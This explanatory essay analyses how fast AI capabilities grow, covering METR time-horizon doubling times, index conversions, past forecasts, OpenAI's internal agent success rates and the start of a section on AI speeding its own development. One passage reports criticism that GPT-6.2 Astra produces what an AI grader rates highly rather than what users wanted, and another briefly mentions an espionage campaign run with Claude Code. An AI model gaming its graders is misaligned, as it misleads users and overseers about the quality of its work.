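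A ranking avoids the problem of units, because stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. But different measures can produce different orders, as loss and the index do for GPT-4.5 and o3. A ranking also can't measure speed. Lewis imagines a company that goes from its current model to a much stronger one. The top of the ranking rises by one place if the company releases only the final model, but by 100 places in the same time if it releases 100 small upgrades along the way.

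An index can be more informative than a ranking without being a true scale. Lewis accepts that people can often put differences in a rough order even when they can't measure them. On Anthropic's version of the index, o3 is 22 points above GPT-4o, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet is three points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost any reasonable curve would leave the first gap larger than the second, but a different curve could easily change the ratio between them from roughly seven to one.

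## Calculating how fast capabilities grow

On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the time horizon is the same size step, so researchers can express the speed of progress as doublings per year. For METR's suite, this rate measures how quickly the tasks that models can do half the time are getting longer, whether or not one accepts Lewis's objections to treating such a scale as a measure of capability itself.

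### From horizons to a doubling time

The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep only the models that had the longest horizon so far when they came out. Companies also release small, cheap models, and including these would flatten the line even if the best models were improving as fast as ever.
2. Take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that a rise of 1 means a doubling.
3. Plot the logarithms against the models' release dates and fit a straight line.
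4. Divide 365 by the slope. If the line rises by 2.8 doublings a year, the doubling time is about 130 days.

The equation of the line is log₂ h = a + t/d, where h is the horizon, t is the number of days from the starting date to the release, d is the doubling time in days, and a is the height of the line at the starting date.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the growth rate. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. That is a 91-fold increase in 32 months, or about 6.5 doublings, so the horizon doubled every 4.9 months, or about 150 days. METR's line through the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. The line is the better estimate because it depends less on whether the first or last model was unusual.

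Exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that calculating a model's horizon doesn't involve release dates, so the horizons could have followed any kind of curve. A timing error that doubles every horizon adds 1 to a and leaves d unchanged. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

### METR's estimates

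The best-known figure, a doubling about every seven months, dates from March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR published new estimates for version 1.1 beside those for the first suite, with confidence intervals for some of them:

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
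|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | About 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is shorter than the 131 days in the table but longer than the 89 days, so by itself it isn't evidence that growth sped up during 2026.

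These figures are easy to mix up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) states that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

The change of suite accounts for the difference between the doubling times of 165 and 131 days. METR's estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for recent models rose, so the line between them became steeper. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the first suite gives 5.7 doublings and version 1.1 gives 6.5. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest from the higher one for Opus 4.5.

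METR describes the change as 20% more rapid progress. More precisely, the doubling time fell by 21%, which means 26% more doublings per year. The two lines also use slightly different sets of models, because METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first suite.

The figure for the whole record stayed the same because METR had no version 1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. These early points strongly affect the slope of a long line. Version 1.1 lowered GPT-4's result and raised those of recent models, so the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

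### A year of growth at each rate

A horizon of h₀ grows to h₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. Starting from five hours, roughly where Opus 4.5 stood in late 2025, one year of growth gives these results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Multiplied by | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 | 50 hours |

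After a second year, the horizons would be about 66, 240 and 510 hours. The fastest rate gives a horizon nearly three times as long as the slowest rate does after one year, and nearly eight times as long after two, so the choice of rate matters much less for a forecast for next year than for a forecast for 2030.

### A check against the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, offers a partial check. Epoch estimated in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon.

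At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one about every 130 days. This is almost exactly METR's estimate for models since 2023.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the rule comes from METR's own horizons. Converting the index back into doublings therefore largely reproduces the trend behind the rule. The check mainly tests whether the index has kept rising at the same pace since the rule was made. Capability scores and horizons have also both risen year after year, so they would seem closely related even if the link between them were loose.

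The doubling time also depends on how many points count as a doubling. It would be 3.4 months at four points and 5.1 months at six. The choice of dates matters too. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a rise of about 19 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 3.1 months. But this comparison ends on a record score, so it probably overstates the trend.

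The rule applies to the 80% horizon, whereas the doubling times above are for the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two have grown at similar rates over the long run, but their growth rates can differ for months. On the first suite, the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Someone tracking only the 80% horizon in late 2025 could have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

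Benjamin Todd's estimate that the most powerful available models can do 30- to 40-hour tasks relies on the same kind of conversion, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. Under the five-point rule, a five-point error in a model's score would halve or double its estimated horizon. These models also score higher than any that METR had tested when people worked out the rule, so nobody had checked that it holds for them.

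### Start dates, unreleased models and saturation

Fitting a line from 2019 means treating GPT-2 and the latest agents as part of one process. Starting in 2024 gives more weight to the period when companies began training models to reason at length, which is more relevant if that change was lasting. But it leaves fewer data points, and METR gives no confidence interval for either of its estimates from 2024 onwards. An analyst who picks the start date after seeing the chart can also make almost any change in the growth rate look larger.

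Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI, which complicates this choice. About three of the 6.5 doublings in time horizon between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 took place below 30 minutes. If those doublings were unusually easy, each doubling since then represents a larger improvement, and the case that capability has accelerated is stronger than the chart of horizons suggests.

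Estimates of growth also depend on whether analysts include models that companies have not released. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation that had access to Anthropic's test scores for every model it had built, including three internal models better than any available to the public. From October 2025, these scores rose about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace, but that adding the internal models rules this out. Adding them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

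Internal models give a more current picture of what a company can build, but they can make growth falsely appear to accelerate if the analyst dates older models by their public release and the newest ones by when the company finished them. If companies usually release a model three months after finishing it, the last few points would appear three months too early compared with the rest, and the end of the line would look too steep. One company's record can also rise faster than the best score across all companies. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

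Frequent releases can also distort the line. If a company replaces one large upgrade with five small ones, the chart gains more record-setting points even though the final model is no better. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with a score for every day, taken from straight lines drawn between successive records, and reached the same general conclusions.

Saturation affects the most recent points, which matter most for judging whether growth has changed. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on version 1.1, and this applied to the newest model on its chart, Mythos Preview. A growth rate that depends heavily on such a point is also unreliable.

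In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the suite had run out of hard tasks only at the 50% standard and still had plenty of room at 80%. He is right that the 80% horizon was still measurable, and analysts can calculate a growth rate from it. Marcus also cites an earlier chart by Naam that shows Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on the Epoch index, even though the model looked like a break with the past on another measure.

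### Straight lines and curves

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If the line curves upwards, the doubling time is getting shorter. METR's first study used models from early 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted their time horizons much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date.

METR also rejects the logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. If the data still look exponential, tiny changes in the points would lead to very different estimates of the curve's ceiling. The data therefore can't show when growth will slow, though it may eventually do so.

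Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in April 2026. It fitted eight curve shapes to the early part of each record, used each to predict later scores, then added one more model to the data and repeated this. It judged the shapes mainly by their prediction error over the next six months. This penalises curves that fit past data closely but soon go wrong, as complicated curves can easily do.

A pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest, best predicted progress on time horizons, the Epoch index and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several upward curves predicted progress on each measure almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The forecasts would soon differ greatly, because two straight lines imply that the rate of improvement changed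 only once, while a hyperbola implies that time horizons become infinite within a few years.

Cotra (2026) gives a reason the horizon might eventually rise sharply in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project that takes years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. If this were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also make steady progress on projects of any size, with one agent handing out the work and others doing it.

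Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In that case, the horizon could rise very quickly once it passes a few weeks, even if models improved no faster than before. One of her colleagues at METR has suggested instead measuring long tasks by how long a large team of people would need to complete them.

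### How much one result can show

When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, many people took it as evidence that the line had bent. The model came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. The three rates in the worked example would have predicted the following horizons:

- 6.5 hours with a doubling time of 196 days
- 7.5 hours with a doubling time of 131 days
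- 8.1 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months

The 12-hour result is higher than all of these, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so all three predictions fall within it. A true figure of 5.3 hours would mean there had been almost no progress since Opus 4.5, while 66 hours would mean the horizon had doubled every three weeks. Lee therefore concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

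A trend line fitted to many models is more certain than the estimate for any one of them. On version 1.1, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and the interval for the whole record on the first suite is 162 to 223 days. The intervals come close but don't overlap, which is moderate evidence that growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run average. It isn't conclusive, because the two trend lines share many models and come from different suites.

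The intervals for the two suites since 2023, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap considerably. METR notes that they describe how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share 155 tasks, 53 of them revised. So the overlap doesn't show that the difference between 165 and 131 days is just chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different underlying trend.

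The range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speed-up has a similar problem. If the doubling time was four months before the change, a speed-up in that range would shorten it to between about six weeks and three months. A speed-up of 1.3 would be hard to distinguish from the effect of revising a task suite.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart have a short but informative record. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters from the AI Futures Project, included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. That August, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader replied that this seemed to be strong evidence against the curve.

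The reader was right about the level, since Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about a ninth of the value predicted for December. But Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, so the prediction was only about four months late. When growth is this fast, a forecast that is a few months off can be wrong about the level by a factor of nine. Part of the increase between the two models may come from METR's change of suite in between.

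The curve then rose above the measured results again. According to Naam, the scenario said that by November 2026 models could do tasks that take people months. The Information reported that month that the best result on METR's new suite was about one working week.

Ajeya Cotra made a more cautious forecast on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend, a little under two doublings a year, would give a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

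Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months left. She did not take the number literally, but she noted that of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, including four reliably. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

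To go from 12 hours to 100 in ten months, the horizon would have to double every 3.3 months. The starting point matters as much as the rate, as a calculation with METR's 131-day doubling time shows:

| Opus 4.6's true horizon in February | Horizon ten months later |
|---|---|
| 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval | About 26 hours |
| 12 hours, METR's estimate | About 60 hours |
| 66 hours, the top of the interval | About 330 hours |

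The January forecast has so far been more accurate than the revision. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's original range and well below 100. Growth from five hours in November 2025 to 40 is three doublings in a year, or one every four months. However, the 40-hour figure is rounded and comes from a different suite, and companies have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra. Cotra had also predicted that by the end of the year METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure agents.

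METR's revisions also affect longer-range forecasts. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included real progress in new models and the switch to version 1.1 of METR's suite, so some of the change came from measuring older models differently.

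### Growth in other fields

METR's doubling times already cover some hacking tasks, but they don't show how fast that ability grows on its own.

The exponential trends that METR found outside software look similar to the one in software. If the horizons in two fields grow at the same rate, the field with the shorter horizon lags the other by a fixed time. Suppose models can do 12-hour tasks in software but only 24-minute tasks in another occupation. The second horizon is 30 times shorter, or about five doublings behind. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach 12 hours in about 21 months. If it doubled only once a year, it would take almost five years, so the growth rate in each field matters more than the present gap.

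Mathematics is the clearest case of fast growth outside software. Epoch AI built an index from several mathematics competitions and benchmarks, and found the same jump followed by faster progress among reasoning models. But companies have focused on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check the answers and reward a model for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks without such checks.

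The machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2 is the only measure in the study that shows no acceleration. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a change of speed would be hard to detect, and the benchmark is weak evidence that progress on it has been steady.

Even less data exists over time for work that depends on judgement. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure performance at only one date, so METR would have to repeat the tests on later models before anyone could calculate a growth rate.

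## Checking benchmark results against real work

The growth rates for time horizons and the Epoch index come mostly from tasks that a program can score. In ordinary work, by contrast, Lee describes how one task is often connected to others, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A model could therefore improve much faster on benchmarks than at a job.

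The most direct check is to record what happens when employees hand their own work to agents. OpenAI and Google have both published such records for their own staff, and the agents do far worse than their benchmark results suggest. The size of the gap is hard to determine because these records are more difficult to interpret than a test score.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026. It used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on the chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

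Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI published estimated rates for agents working without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on a day's work or less, because the intern works under human direction and its success depends heavily on that direction.

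The kind of work affects AI agents' completion rates more than doubling its length does. OpenAI gives these rates for three narrow tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds three broader categories, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
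|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These figures don't fit well with a common explanation for AI's uneven results, which is that AI does best where a program can check the answer because companies can then use reinforcement learning. Agents did worst at writing the code that runs finished models, even though a program can test much of that code. Communication is near the top, and it includes work such as progress reports, which no program can properly score.

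One possible reason is that the code has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct, while a report only has to be good enough. The classifier may also detect a broken program more easily than a mediocre summary. If so, agents are worse at communication than the 69% suggests.

### From success rates to a time horizon

OpenAI's two rates for October are enough for a rough time horizon, using the logistic curve that METR fits to its own results:

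1. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.
2. The odds of success are 46/54, or 0.85, for the shorter tasks and 35/65, or 0.54, for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore cuts the odds by a little over a third, which makes the steepness of the curve, b, about 0.66.
3. The curve then crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes.
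4. The same calculation for March gives about 51 minutes and 13 minutes.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is only slightly slower than METR's estimates of 3.6 to 4.3 months. But the horizon itself was much shorter, at 2.2 hours. The best result on METR's new suite was about 40 hours, or a working week, which is around 18 times as long.

The 80% horizon, by contrast, hardly grew, but this is weak evidence that performance on real work stayed flat while benchmark results improved rapidly. The 80% horizon lies far below both ranges of task length, so estimating it depends on extending the curve, and small changes in the rates can change it a lot. If the October rates had been 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 50% horizon would have been 2.6 hours, not much longer than before, while the 80% horizon would have doubled to 34 minutes.

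### Naam's argument

The writer Ramez Naam uses the 80% horizon to argue that influential charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

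Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, so the predicted horizons must have been almost nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

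Exponential growth can close a large gap fairly quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, real work would be 22 months behind the benchmarks. For Google's factor of 41, the lag would be 23 months. Naam replies that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the extrapolated METR trend implied.

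Naam has good grounds for saying that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in an office. METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had said the same. The size of the gap is less certain. The upper estimate comes from a conversion rule, not a test, and an error of five index points would turn the factor of 33 into about 17 or 66. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker still, since it comes from a few months of data on the less robust of the two horizons. Naam could cite OpenAI's monthly charts, which have more data points than the calculation above, but the 50% horizon doesn't show the same stagnation over nearly the same period.

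### Experts, impossible requests and interruptions

Part of the gap may come from the people used for comparison. A specialist may be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist who already knows the company's systems, a job rated at 16 minutes could take METR's programmers up to 160 minutes. With the full tenfold correction, the factor of 33 would shrink to about three and Google's 41 to about four, and real work would lag the benchmarks by seven to nine months. But nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks. If the estimates assume an ordinary skilled worker, this correction doesn't apply.

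Employees also make requests that are unclear or impossible, whereas METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing instructions. This affects the 80% horizon most. If one request in five were impossible, an agent that completed all the others would succeed on only 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability. If 10% of OpenAI's requests were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%. The 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 to 3.0 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes.

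Naam has already raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so it shouldn't be raised again for the same reasons. He finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

A third difference is that in real work, an employee can interrupt the agent. Nobody steps in during METR's tests, so an agent that makes a mistake may notice it and recover. A researcher who sees the same mistake at work will probably correct it, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success. The rate of unassisted success in real work could therefore understate what agents can do alone, even if it is a fair record of how often they succeeded without help.

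For the same reason, total success is higher than unassisted success. If people still stepped in during at least half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, an unassisted rate of 35% would mean a total of at least 70%. People have probably had to step in less often since the period the September figures cover, so the true total may be lower.

Other errors would make OpenAI's rates too high. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and the classifier may miss some of these. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, in the newsletter thezvi, criticizes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for being very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. A company that uses AI to grade such a model needs people to check a sample of the grades.

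GitHub projects merged 90% of agent-started pull requests, a more favorable result. But a person may have corrected the code first, so the figure measures how often the combined work of agent and person was acceptable.

### When people choose the tasks

OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as the models improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these changes may explain part of the rise in the agents' success.

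An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on difficult coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 20% of requests and difficult coding the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring's share grows to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of task.

OpenAI's data suggest that a change in the mix of tasks probably raised agents' success rates somewhat. Between January and August, agents' output grew in every category of research work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, the two tasks at which agents later had the highest success rates. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex work, which would tend to lower the rates. The published figures don't show which effect was larger among tasks of two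 to four hours.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the task and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further on new data. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

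With random assignment, neither the choice of task nor the users' preferences can explain the difference, except by chance. The gain from the newer model therefore carried over to people doing real engineering work. But the experiment covered only one task, scored by running time, which a computer can measure. A similar experiment on planning a research project would be a harder test, and someone would first have to decide how to compare the plans.

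### Heavy use despite frequent failure

OpenAI's researchers use agents more and more, even though the agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks when working without human help. The amounts below are what each researcher's daily use would cost at OpenAI's customer prices.

| | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
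| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Agent use rose from half an agent-workday (eight hours of continuous running) per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once during their busiest periods, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

This growth is weak evidence of how much work the agents finish. An agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds as much running time as one that spends it solving the problem, and the researchers don't pay for the computing time. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in another internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a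 model from 2024. These answers show enthusiasm, but the choices were hypothetical.

Changes in behaviour are more convincing. OpenAI reports that activity has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and it knows of no shift to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at office hours that several teams held for the same purpose, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to be getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues, which fits the 72% success rate on technical questions.

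A simple calculation shows why it can make sense to use an agent that often fails. Suppose a researcher explains a task, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. On average, the agent saves time if explaining and checking take less time than the success rate multiplied by the length of the task:

- For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is 83 minutes.
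- For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, it is 126 minutes.

The longer task leaves more time for checking, even though the agent fails more often. An 80% success rate is therefore too strict a standard for judging whether agents are useful, at least where people can reliably spot failures. The calculation assumes that every bad result gets caught, so it doesn't apply where failures are hard to spot.

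### Work that depends on judgement

In November, models designed AI evaluations for Kinniment and colleagues, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

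The two verdicts are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being something its staff would use. Together they suggest that models have improved at designing tests, but not yet enough to help people who design them professionally. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

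The models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments matters outside philosophy, because a model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one also supervises other agents poorly. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims about AI, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to test them.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar weakness. They think they are still better than agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce. When researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. Some of the people who worked on pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. People may overrate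 their own part in such conversations. One researcher who felt better than the agents at picking ideas had no confidence that this would last.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence that it cannot, from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval. Like METR's results, this evidence concerns especially demanding work, and models could do well in many ordinary jobs without passing such a test.

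Another difficulty is that business results can take months to arrive. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

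The model did an impressive amount of work from a short request, and much of it required choices that no one had specified. But the goal was income, and a convincing plan is poor evidence that the business would earn any. Mollick also asked the model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. Anyone can judge that project by pressing the keys, and the games worked on the first try. A benchmark can include thousands of tasks like the keyboard but very few like the business, because scoring each business would take a year and real customers.

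### Getting it right every time

An average success rate also does not show how consistent a model is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports results from a test in which models use real spreadsheets and reports to answer analysts' questions, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions.

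A model that answers 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts could have very different success rates on a single attempt. If it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, its single-attempt rate would also be 62.5%. If every question had the same chance of a correct answer each time, the rate would be about 91%, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. The second kind of model is right far more often, but any of its answers might be wrong. The first is easier to use safely because its users can learn which questions to avoid.

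Partial credit can hide unreliability in a similar way. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would average 95% on a test that gives partial credit, but it would meet all ten requirements only about 60% of the time. Some tests of professional work now require a model to meet all of them. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission passes only if it meets every requirement, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero. A law firm would apply much the same standard before sending a document to a client.

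### Problems with answers a computer can check

In the same year as the low success rates at OpenAI, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, the language the Fermat project used, and Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000 lines.

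These are real results rather than benchmark scores. No one had a solution that could have leaked into the training data, and the checker rejects a false proof however persuasively it is written. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Cutting the proof by 99.6% makes it much easier for mathematicians to study and learn from, though no more certain.

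With a reliable checker, an agent can also be useful even if it usually fails. Suppose an agent has only a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The computer throws away the failures, so they use only computing time. Without a checker, somebody would have to read 300 plausible proofs to find the three or so that work.

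Real attempts are less independent than this. When METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, it usually got the same outcome. Agents gain more from trying different approaches or dividing the problem, as they did in the Fermat project.

Famous proofs also include only successes, much as published incidents include only failures. They show that AI can solve extremely hard problems, but calculating a success rate would require a list of every problem that companies tried. A 25% success rate on one kind of code is therefore compatible with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the rate describes typical attempts at routine work, while the proof required only one successful attempt.

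### Influence outside the laboratory

Outside AI companies, the effort needed to check a result may predict where agents will have influence better than the length of the task does. A business can let agents act with little supervision where tests catch most failures and it can undo the rest, as with much ordinary software. In law or medicine, where checking takes a lot of effort, an agent that succeeds half the time may save little effort overall. Agents in those fields are more likely to have influence by advising people who then decide what to do.

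Low reliability limits misuse less than it limits ordinary work. An attacker can tell when a break-in has worked and can tolerate many failures. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code failed against most of its roughly 30 targets but still got into a few. An agent with the same success rate would be useless to a company that needed it to handle 30 customers' accounts correctly.

Unreliable agents can also have a lot of influence if people don't check their work. If an agent has permission to change a live database, its changes affect the business whether or not they are right.

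## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies rely heavily on agents to develop new AI models. This could create a feedback loop in which better models help researchers produce the next models sooner, and those models help them even more. People call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they disagree about what the term covers. OpenAI uses it for any process in which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement.

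To tell whether AI is speeding up its own development, assessors have to distinguish three possible effects: researchers finish individual tasks, such as writing the program for an experiment, faster; a company's research as a whole moves faster; and its models' capabilities grow faster than before. Researchers can finish tasks much faster while capability growth speeds up very little.

### Faster tasks

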